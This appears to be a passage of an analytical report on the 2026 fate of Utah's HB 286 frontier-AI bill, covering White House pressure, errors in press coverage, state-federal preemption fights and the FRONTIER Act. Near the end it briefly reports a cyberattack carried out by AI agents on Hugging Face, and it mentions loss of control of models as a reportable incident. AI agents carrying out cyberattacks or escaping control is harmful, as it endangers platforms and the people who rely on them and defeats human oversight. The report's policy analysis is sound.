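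The evidence of White House influence is much stronger for the period after the memo. On 17 February, Senator McKell, who was supposed to carry HB 286 in the Senate, called it "refreshing" that the White House was engaging with the Legislature. He said if legislators had to "walk away" from the bill, they would still work on AI and child safety. Schultz said the House would keep talking to the White House about HB 286, but he committed only to HB 438.

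McKell and Senate President Stuart Adams also told Deseret News that a patchwork of state rules could threaten national security during a global AI race. The newspaper described state leaders as wary of defending the bill because the administration might take legal action. By 3 March it was reporting that they had "backed away" from HB 286.

McKell's remark is telling because he had agreed to sponsor the bill, yet five days after the memo he was openly discussing abandoning it. The statements from Schultz and Adams are harder to interpret. They may have changed their minds because of the White House, or they may have already disliked the bill and found the president a convenient reason not to pass it.

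Melissa McKay, the child safety advocate who had organized the billboards, gave the most direct account of the memo's effect. She told Axios that it had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill. McKay had followed the bill closely and lobbied legislative leaders, so she was well placed to notice if legislators changed their positions. But she was also campaigning against White House interference, and Axios did not quote her naming any legislator who had changed position. Her account is also compatible with other causes, because a memo most easily creates conflicting opinions among legislators who already have doubts.

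Some news coverage inferred the cause mainly from the order of events. Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* called HB 286 one of the "first apparent casualties" of the administration's campaign against state AI laws. It also said that an AI bill backed by Florida's Republican governor had stalled after the White House reportedly opposed it. The Florida case makes it more plausible that such pressure worked on Republican legislators, but it doesn't show why Utah's House acted as it did. KUER was more careful and wrote in February that the memo seemed to have worked, but also that the bill had been stalled since the start of the month.

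Opposition within Utah could also have kept the bill circled. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning Utah group, said HB 286 contained requirements that would be very difficult to meet and called it "the opposite of what Utah leadership was looking for last year". Margaret Busse, who directed the state Department of Commerce and oversaw the AI office, agreed with Cullimore that Utah should regulate how companies deploy AI and not how they develop it. Her department would have had to administer the bill's reporting system.

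Both of them spoke after the memo, so their remarks do not prove that the bill faced the same resistance beforehand. TechNet's January testimony shows earlier industry opposition, but HB 286 still passed the only stage where legislators voted on it.

The White House probably helped keep the bill from returning to the floor. Before the memo, House leaders could have settled their questions through an amendment and let Fiefia try again. Afterward, a vote would have put members on record for or against a bill that the president's office had called unfixable, which gave leaders a strong reason to avoid one even if they thought the drafting problems could be solved.

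### Whether HB 286 would otherwise have become law

Without White House pressure, HB 286 might have passed the House. Its committee vote was unanimous, and representatives readily supported HB 438. Passing the Senate would have been much harder. Cullimore had concerns about HB 286, and he could not find enough votes even for HB 438, which he sponsored.

The Senate's rejection of HB 438 is only indirect evidence about HB 286. Senators worried that the chatbot bill would cover ordinary educational and health tools, while HB 286 applied to a few very large developers. Some who voted against HB 438 might have preferred a bill that required disclosure and let companies write their own safety plans. The vote also came after the memo, so it cannot show how senators would have acted without White House pressure.

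The HB 438 vote shows that late industry objections could defeat an AI bill in the Senate even when leaders wanted it to pass. Companies had at least as much reason to oppose HB 286, which carried penalties of up to $3 million. Cox had not clearly endorsed the bill either. After the session he told PBS Utah that "some bills even here" had tried to stifle AI innovation, though he did not name HB 286.

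Fiefia's claim that the administration kept his bill from reaching a vote is therefore plausible for the weeks after 12 February. KSL's headline, which said that Utah had built a shield against AI harm and the White House had "knocked it down", is an overstatement. The White House probably deprived HB 286 of its best chance of a House vote, but the bill would more likely than not have failed in the Senate anyway.

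## April 2026: the bill as an example in the dispute over who regulates AI

Six weeks after Utah's session ended, three articles published within two days presented HB 286 as a sign of a national conflict over AI regulation. The second seems to draw on the first, and the third credits the second, so their agreement on a point is not independent confirmation.

### The three articles

The Associated Press published Riccardi's report on 19 April. It opens with Fiefia telling about a dozen Republican activists in Riverton, a suburb of Salt Lake City, that AI would be "our biggest fight". Riccardi used the campaign to show that Trump's party wanted more regulation than his administration did. He cited a March Quinnipiac poll in which about nine in ten Democrats and six in ten Republicans wanted the government more involved in AI.

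Riccardi also grouped Fiefia with other former technology workers who had become state legislators. Fiefia co-chairs the AI task force of the Future Caucus, a network of younger lawmakers, with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. Priestley said 166 of Vermont's 482 registered lobbyists had weighed in on her data privacy bill, which the governor vetoed. Another member, Alex Bores, wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A pro-AI campaign committee had spent $2.3 million against him.

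Riccardi wrote that the administration "helped block" HB 286, which is a defensible summary. But he also wrote that the administration sent a letter to the Senate and that the bill "quickly died", without mentioning that the House had circled the bill a week before the memo.

The technology news site The Next Web published *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI. States and Congress keep saying no* on the same day. The article was mainly about the federal campaign against state laws, but it opened and closed with Fiefia's story. It called HB 286 modest for an AI bill and said the White House had "treated it as existential". It also argued that if the federal government would neither regulate AI nor let states do so, nobody would. That is too broad, because the White House had asked Congress for some child safety rules and wanted states to keep enforcing their general laws. It is closer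 to the truth for catastrophic risk, on which the White House had proposed no duties for developers.

The Next Web reported that Leading the Future, a political committee started by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor AI-friendly policies and uniform federal rules. It also reported that the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which planned to back candidates who support AI safeguards.

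The business news site PYMNTS summarized that article on 20 April in *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026). The summary called HB 286 the "latest flashpoint" and described a "three-way standoff" in which states legislated, the executive branch prepared to sue and Congress struggled to arbitrate. It contained little new reporting, but its framing made the failed state bill easy to use as shorthand for the whole dispute.

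Both of the later articles contain errors:

- They report that HB 286 died in the Senate. It never left the House.
- They give $1 million as the limit on penalties. In the Utah Legislature's first substitute, that limit applied only to a first violation, and each later one could cost up to $3 million. Ten violations could therefore have cost a company $28 million.
- They report that the Commerce Department had published its review of state AI laws. It had not.
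- The Next Web describes Senator Daniel McCay, Fiefia's primary opponent, as having "helped kill the bill". McCay sat in the Senate, which never received the bill.
- PYMNTS calls Fiefia a former Google executive. According to Riccardi, he was a salesperson who rose to manage a team.
- PYMNTS also writes that the bill applied only to systems trained at the highest computing thresholds. A large frontier developer would have needed a child protection plan even for a popular chatbot that ran on a smaller model.

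Most of these mistakes make the bill seem milder than it was or overstate how directly the White House contributed to its failure. Readers who believe that officials wrote to the Senate majority leader and that the bill then died in the Senate will naturally infer that the letter killed it.

### The White House framework, the task force and the missing review

On 20 March the White House sent Congress a four-page proposal for a federal AI law. The *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and general laws on matters such as fraud, consumer protection and child safety. They could not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for otherwise lawful activities, or penalize developers when somebody else uses a model to break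 the law.

A federal law along these lines would probably have displaced HB 286's public safety plan, which covered how companies assess and manage models before release. Fiefia could have repeated his argument that the bill did not regulate development, a term the White House did not define. But the White House said states should be excluded because development is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. That reasoning applies to a state office that collects reports of stolen model weights.

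The child protection plan would also have been at risk. The framework protects "generally applicable" child protection laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, whereas HB 286 would have created a duty only for certain AI developers. In the plan's place, the White House wanted Congress to require AI services that minors are likely to use to check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. On catastrophic risk, it asked only that national security agencies have the expertise to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns, partly by consulting developers. It proposed no published safety plans, incident reports or whistleblower protection.

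The framework fits the interpretation that officials called HB 286 "unfixable" because they objected to any state duties on frontier developers. However, it came five weeks after the White House memo, so it is not direct evidence of what they were thinking in February.

The administration's second measure was litigation. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January in a one-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026). She or a designee would lead it, and its members would come from offices including the Office of the Solicitor General and the Civil Division.

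The task force took its first major step within days of the April articles. The AI company xAI had sued Colorado on 9 April over a law against discrimination by AI systems. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, according to a commentary by Andy Jung for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). The court blocked enforcement three days later. In June, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reported no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to go to court against a state AI law. This is consistent with the Colorado case only if Levy meant lawsuits that the government itself started.

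The third measure, the Commerce Department's review, was due on 11 March. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that by 24 April the department had published neither the review nor its rules linking broadband money to state AI laws, and that the Federal Trade Commission had not issued its statement on preemption. On 22 June WLF reported that all three were still missing. The Next Web was therefore wrong to claim that the department published the review on time and flagged laws in California, Colorado and New York. Observers had expected the department to choose those states, which may explain the mistake.

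None of these measures could have stopped HB 286 directly. The task force could challenge only enacted laws, the review covered existing laws, and the framework had no legal force. While a bill was pending, the administration could only try to persuade legislators or make them worry about what might follow.

### Disagreement in Congress

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the most detailed federal proposal on 18 March, two days before the White House framework. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act was a 291-page discussion draft that she had not formally introduced. She saw it as a starting point for talks on a national standard, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026).

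Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would have replaced some state AI rules with substantial federal ones. According to her office's summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI developers would have a duty to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users, and chatbot companies would have specific duties to protect children. The Department of Energy would evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. The Next Web reported that the draft would also preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, the subject of half of HB 286.

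Blackburn and the White House both wanted one national rulebook but disagreed about its contents. Her draft would have let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective AI systems, while the White House warned Congress against open-ended liability. The draft would also have declared that training AI on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use. The White House believed such training was legal but wanted the courts to decide. Her draft would also have ended Section 230, which shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The White House had not requested that change.

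Republicans also needed Democratic support to pass a law. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had a more modest bill under which a federal AI center would help agencies develop voluntary practices. WLF argued that the bill could eventually displace state laws by implication, but it would not have settled the question soon. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned in March that a lack of consensus could doom the White House's effort. By late April House Republicans had released data privacy bills and said they would turn to AI next.

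### State bills and the attorneys general

The Next Web counted 635 AI bills in state legislatures in 2024, of which 99 became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 145 became law. Such totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill, but Riccardi also put the number of state proposals above 1,000. The policy director of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that legislators introduced more in 2026 than the year before.

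These figures are weaker evidence for both sides than they seem. Only 145 of the 1,208 bills became laws that companies might have to follow, and many of those laws probably have nothing to do with building AI models. By the same count, the share of bills that became law fell from about 16 percent to 12 percent. About seven in eight state AI bills failed in 2025, so HB 286's failure was ordinary.

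Both April articles cited 36 attorneys general as opponents of preemption. These attorneys general had signed a letter dated 25 November 2025, before Trump's executive order. They came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Utah was one of four states that led the effort, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) announcement *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). They were responding to a proposal to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*.

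The signers opposed a blanket ban and asked Congress to work with states on federal rules, so the letter does not show that all 36 would oppose the White House framework. For example, Tennessee signed it, but its attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, told NPR that the framework was a move in a positive direction. He had found the earlier proposal for a ten-year moratorium "really, genuinely scary" because it would have locked out officials with the authority and will to enforce rules.

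### The case for one national standard

AI companies generally train one model and offer it across the country. A state law on how a company develops that model therefore affects users in every other state, whose voters had no say in it. This is the strongest argument for leaving frontier models to Congress, and it applies even to a well-written state law. The argument is weaker for chatbot rules, because a company can more easily change how a finished product treats users in one state.

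A second argument concerns cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that companies face definitions, duties and enforcement standards that differ from state to state. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, wrote that these differences could raise compliance costs and create legal uncertainty. HB 286 would have added to the differences.

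Still, the California, New York and Utah rules did not conflict, so a company could have met all three by following the strictest on each point. The cost argument is stronger if dozens of states pass such laws, or if a state's law covers small companies.

Supporters of a national standard also worry about China. A letter to the Commerce Department, published by Representative Gabe Evans's office, argued that conflicting state rules threatened American leadership in AI and that general laws already protected consumers from many of its risks. Those laws cover fraud and defective products, but they rarely require a company to disclose a danger before anyone is hurt. HB 286 was intended to require that disclosure.

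### The case for state laws

The main argument for letting states regulate AI was that Congress had not passed a law to replace theirs. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told NPR that she disliked a patchwork of state laws and would welcome strong federal legislation, but wanted states to keep their power to act until it existed. Riki Parikh, policy director of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, also preferred a federal standard in principle but thought the White House's version was too weak to replace state laws.

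States can also respond faster. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, said they are the first to see a problem and can act on it quickly. State laws give Congress evidence too. If one state requires incident reports and another does not, federal legislators can see whether the reports were useful.

Legislating quickly can cause problems. Colorado's legislature passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it with a narrower one in 2026, so companies had to prepare for requirements that the state never enforced. A state that regulates a widely used model is also experimenting on people who live in other states.

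Paxton and Parikh therefore shared the White House's goal of a single standard, but disagreed with it about what should happen in the meantime and how much a federal law must do before it overrides state laws. On frontier safety, the states had the better case in April 2026, because the White House wanted to remove state duties without proposing federal ones. Blackburn's draft offered more in exchange, but it had no clear path through Congress.

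### Whether Utah was typical of Republican-led states

*Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, an update from the state legislation tracking firm MultiState, identified a pattern in which the administration resisted California-style safety rules for frontier models but let bills on companion chatbots go ahead. Utah fits this pattern well, since the White House opposed HB 286 and apparently left Fiefia's chatbot bill alone. Other Republican-led states fit it to differing degrees.

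| State | Proposal | Reported federal pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Safety and child protection plans for the largest developers | Private conversations and a public memo | Lapsed in the House |
| Florida | Parental controls on chatbots, AI disclosure and limits on using people's likenesses | Administration opposition, with few details | Passed the Senate, but the House did not take it up |
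| Tennessee | Rules for frontier models and companion chatbots | White House suggestion to cover only chatbots | Sponsor removed the frontier rules |
| Missouri | Broad liability for harm from AI | Administration resistance and a possible loss of broadband money | Stalled |
| Louisiana | AI bills that the AP did not name | Administration resistance, with no details | Stalled |
| Ohio | Ban on legal personhood for AI | None | Sponsor was still rewriting it in March |

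Tennessee offers the clearest evidence of federal influence on a bill's text. On 24 March Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, promoted his bill to a Senate committee as a way to protect children. Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed its frontier rules and said the White House had suggested the change. But Fiefia reportedly received no offer of an amendment. The White House published its framework between the two disputes, so by April its officials may have been better prepared to say which rules they could accept.

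In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis championed the state's AI bill, and the Senate passed it by a large margin. House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up and told reporters he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios. No Utah leader so openly linked a decision to stop HB 286 to Trump's policy. DeSantis added AI to the agenda of a special session in late April, but the House still would not advance his bill, Levy reported.

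Florida is also the main exception to MultiState's pattern, because much of DeSantis's bill dealt with children and chatbots. Either the administration did not accept every child safety rule, or Perez was more cautious than the White House required. The available reports do not show which.

Missouri's experience suggests that a threat to withhold federal money can work before anyone carries it out. Opponents of the liability bill warned that the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband funding, MultiState reported, though the Commerce Department had not yet issued the rules for deciding which states would lose money. Democrats in Virginia shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills partly because of similar fears, according to Pluribus News.

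Louisiana is a weak example of federal pressure because Riccardi mentioned its bills in only one sentence, which also covered Missouri, and did not say what they would have done. Ohio is not an example, because Representative Thad Claggett, the Republican sponsor of the bill there, told Axios in March that he would ask for the White House's views only once his bill was ready.

Republican-led states could still pass narrower AI laws. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska all enacted chatbot restrictions in 2026, Levy reported, while MultiState listed Nebraska among the states where frontier bills had stalled or changed under federal pressure. Utah's failure to pass HB 286 was therefore typical, but it was unusual for the White House to put its opposition in writing. That gave reporters a document to quote and made HB 286 the best-known case, although Florida and Tennessee offer stronger evidence that the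 administration's views changed what legislators did.

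## June to December 2026: Fiefia's election and the federal bills

### The primary as a test of AI policy

On 23 June Fiefia beat Senator Daniel McCay in the Republican primary for Utah Senate District 18 by 7,038 votes to 3,088, or 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that he was senator-elect by late November.

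Fiefia had sponsored HB 286 and his opponent, a senator, was glad it had failed, but neither man described the race mainly as a choice about the bill. In interviews for The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), Fiefia credited his victory to "listening". He said voters most often raised affordability, "smart growth" and protecting children online. He thought his work on AI had also helped, because protecting children "will always resonate with Utahns".

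McCay blamed high prices and a national mood against incumbents. He also thought he had suffered for sponsoring about $1 billion in subsidies to bring professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, which is outside his district. Spencer Stokes, a lobbyist and political consultant, said McCay had lost conservative support by pushing to change the state flag. Neither McCay nor Stokes mentioned AI.

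Senate President Stuart Adams and Representative Trevor Lee, two other prominent Republican incumbents, lost the same night. Axios reported that Adams had faced criticism for helping to advance a large data center in Box Elder County. That dispute was about water, energy prices and political donations, so his defeat is weak evidence of whether voters wanted safety rules for AI developers.

Fiefia won by 39 points, while Adams trailed the winner of his three-way race by only 9. This suggests that McCay had problems beyond the general mood, but the hockey subsidies and the flag could explain them just as well as AI. The result is good evidence that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary easily, but weak evidence that Fiefia won because he did so.

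Money from AI groups does not clearly explain the result either. Encode AI gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 in January, but the Tribune's account of the race does not mention spending by AI groups. The large sums went to federal races. Deseret News' *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026) reported that two AI super PACs, Public First and Leading the Future, had together put $1.3 million into Utah's congressional primaries. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates.

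### The proposed three-year freeze

During the primary campaign, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to stop states from passing much of what Fiefia had wanted. They released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

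The draft bill would have barred states for three years from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated what happened once a model was deployed, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The draft contained no protections for children. Obernolte's spokesperson said he wanted Congress to pass those separately.

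In return, the draft offered federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification of frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This was a much better deal for supporters of HB 286 than the White House's March framework, which proposed no such duties. But the law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the freeze could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

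On 16 June, a week before the primary, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Fiefia signed it, although he had not signed the March letter about White House pressure on bills like his own. The signers predicted that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reported.

Their concern was reasonable because the line between development and deployment is hard to draw. Suppose a state bans chatbots from encouraging minors to hurt themselves. The ban applies to a finished product, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply, so it could argue that the state is regulating development. The word "specifically" would help the state answer that argument. Even so, a lawsuit could suspend the law for much of the three years.

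### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part of the draft on frontier models and narrowed its preemption of state laws, according to a Trahan press release republished by Capitol Releases. They introduced the result on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles HB 286. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework", the counterpart of Utah's public safety plan.

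The federal bill would count a frontier developer as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. HB 286 used only revenue, so it would have left out a company that had spent billions but earned little.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also be considerably stricter. It would require an outside audit every year, a duty that Fiefia had dropped from his bill. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The very largest developers would need continuing assessments by an independent organization licensed by the department. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or use, initially for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days.

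Penalties would also be higher, at up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and reporting rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). HB 286 had no daily penalties. If Cairn, the invented developer whose model weights were stolen, qualified as large and sent its federal report 30 days late, it could owe up to $30 million.

### HB 286 under section 9

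Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Under Section 9(c), states could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how others use AI, set rules for their own agencies, and protect minors from harm caused by the use of AI.

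The following table applies the July text to the main duties in HB 286.

| Duty in HB 286 | Effect of section 9 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a public safety plan | Barred | It discloses how a developer manages catastrophic risk |
| Follow that plan | Probably barred | It depends on the state's duty to write a plan |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Barred | They disclose the results of safety tests |
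| Report critical safety incidents | Barred | States could not require new incident reports |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Barred | They disclose catastrophic risks to a state |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Unclear | The rule limits disclosures but does not require any |
| Publish and follow a child protection plan | Survives | States could still protect minors |
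| Publish summaries of child safety assessments | Probably survives | The same exception should apply, even before release |
| Report child safety incidents | Probably survives | The exception should outweigh the bar on incident reports |
| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers | Probably survives | Section 9 covers reports by developers, not by employees |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting process | Unclear | Updates to employees could count as disclosures about risk |

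Most of the risks the child protection plan covers are not catastrophic, so the plan falls largely outside the three barred areas. The exception for minors would also protect it, since the examples listed in that exception include rules on content that promotes self-harm. States could use this exception to impose duties directly on developers, whereas the exception for regulating the use of AI does not allow duties on how developers train, test or release models.

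Reports of harm to individual children are less certain to survive. Section 9 defines incident reporting to include "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not require the harm to be catastrophic. A company could argue that the bar covers reports about its chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself. Utah would have the stronger argument, because a rule requiring reports only about minors is specifically about protecting them.

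If section 9 removed the duties on catastrophic risk, Utah's whistleblower rules would survive in a weaker form. Employees would have fewer violations to report, although they could still report specific threats to public safety or to a minor. Trahan's office lists no federal whistleblower protection in its summary of the FRONTIER Act, so Utah's rules would fill a gap.

The bill also fails to define "new." If the word means obligations beyond the federal ones, Utah could copy the federal duties into state law. If it means obligations that states adopt after the federal law passes, older state laws might survive. Trahan's office implicitly rejects the second reading by naming the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the section.

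Section 9 would also cover more companies than the federal duties do, because it defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. Utah therefore could not require a public safety plan from Alder, the invented company whose model fell below the computing threshold, even though the FRONTIER Act would not require one either. States would lose the chance to test whether smaller models need such plans, though Congress could reasonably decide that they don't.

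California could also lose its power to enforce a safety plan before developers had to produce a federal one, because section 9 has no delayed start and developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. One supporter of the bill, quoted in a release republished by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to remain in force until the federal replacements were ready. The preemption is narrower than in the June draft, but it has no end date, while the June freeze would have expired after three years.

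State attorneys general could still ask to receive developers' reports and could sue under the federal law. For catastrophic risk, the federal law would give Utah stronger duties to enforce than HB 286 would have, provided that Congress and the Commerce Department kept them strong. Utah could not add to those duties if they proved too weak.

### The November summary and the bill's status

Broadband Breakfast reported that a section-by-section summary Trahan published on 19 November describes a bill that would let states keep more protective laws. That would be a major change. The July bill has no general exception for stricter state laws, and the July summary describes a prohibition. If the sponsors have agreed to make the federal rules a minimum, much more of HB 286 could survive.

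The November summary may instead describe the CLAIM Act. Trahan proposed that bill in October, and it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A rule that preserved stricter state liability laws would not change section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, so the July text is the safer basis for judging what would happen to HB 286.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan listed no further action as of 9 September. A week later, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still described the bill as a proposal.

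Senators were working on their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). So negotiators in both chambers were prepared to give the federal government more power over developers than Fiefia had sought for Utah, but they also wanted to limit state regulation of AI.

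On 1 December, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterm elections and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. If her own bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Cox's proposal and Trump's answer

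Governor Cox asked Congress for a national framework on 14 September. He wanted mandatory reports of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, independent evaluations of the most advanced models, and a ban on selling necessary components to China, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*.

The first two items match duties in HB 286. The third goes further than the bill, which did not require outside evaluation. The export ban is a federal matter that a Utah bill could not have addressed. KSL's list does not include HB 286's two central requirements, published safety plans and a child protection plan.

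Cox was responding partly to a cyberattack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He told CBS that the incident "should be very concerning to everyone" and that he was embarrassed by Congress's response. He did not want a moratorium on AI development.

HB 286 might not have required a report on such an attack, because it did not count every loss of control as an incident. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, so it fits Cox's concern better.

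His proposal does not show that he would have signed HB 286. In February, he most firmly defended the states' power to regulate harmful chatbots, which is consistent with asking Congress to regulate frontier development. The FRONTIER Act similarly leaves child safety to the states but restricts their rules on catastrophic risk.

President Trump rejected the case for new rules the same day. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He also claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, KSL reported. Gehrke reported that Trump called concerns about AI a "HOAX".

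Trump's point about existing powers does not address Cox's request for incident reports and whistleblower protection, because officials cannot act on a danger they do not know about. Trump's argument about China is also a poor answer to Cox, who wanted America to lead in AI and proposed tighter limits on what China could buy.

Republican leaders in Congress were less dismissive than Trump but not eager to regulate. KSL reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune was open to "light touch" regulation, while House Speaker Mike Johnson had said companies were primarily responsible for safety. The support of Cox, a Republican governor, added to the case for a federal law, but the law still had no clear path to passage.

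### Plans for a 2027 Utah bill

Fiefia has said he wants to refine the approach in HB 286, but he has not publicly committed to a particular new version. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast left open whether he would introduce a frontier AI bill in the Senate in 2027. Its article mentions no result from the further study that House Speaker Schultz promised in February.

Broadband Breakfast also announced that Fiefia would speak in Washington on 1 December, on a panel about federal preemption and the "patchwork" of state AI laws. He had earlier responded to complaints about a patchwork by saying that states could coordinate. He told Pluribus News in October 2025 that this was why younger legislators were "coming together" through the Future Caucus task force he co-chairs. Coordination would address the burden of conflicting rules, but not the White House's objection to states regulating frontier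 development at all.

In 2027, Utah lawmakers want to restrict the use of AI in election campaigns, according to *It's too late for the midterms* (Rikard-Bell, 2026). Such a bill would regulate how people use AI, so it would avoid the objection Cullimore raised against HB 286.

As a senator, Fiefia could introduce a new frontier AI bill in the chamber where HB 286 seemed least likely to pass. McCay, who opposed HB 286, and Adams, who had worried about a patchwork of state rules, both lost their primaries. Their departures may not be enough for a new bill to pass the Senate, which rejected even the companion chatbot bill by three votes. The bill would also have to pass the House, whose leaders stopped HB 286.

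Fiefia could make a bill easier to pass by keeping only the child protection plan and the whistleblower rules. That version would largely survive section 9 and would address much of Cullimore's concern about regulating development. It could also cover popular chatbots from companies that have never trained a frontier model, which HB 286 left out. But it would omit the public safety plan and the reports on stolen weights, and Utah would have to rely on Congress for both.

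Unless Congress passes a preemption law first, Utah's legislators can still enact all of HB 286 in 2027, though the state could face a federal lawsuit or lose grants under Trump's December 2025 order.
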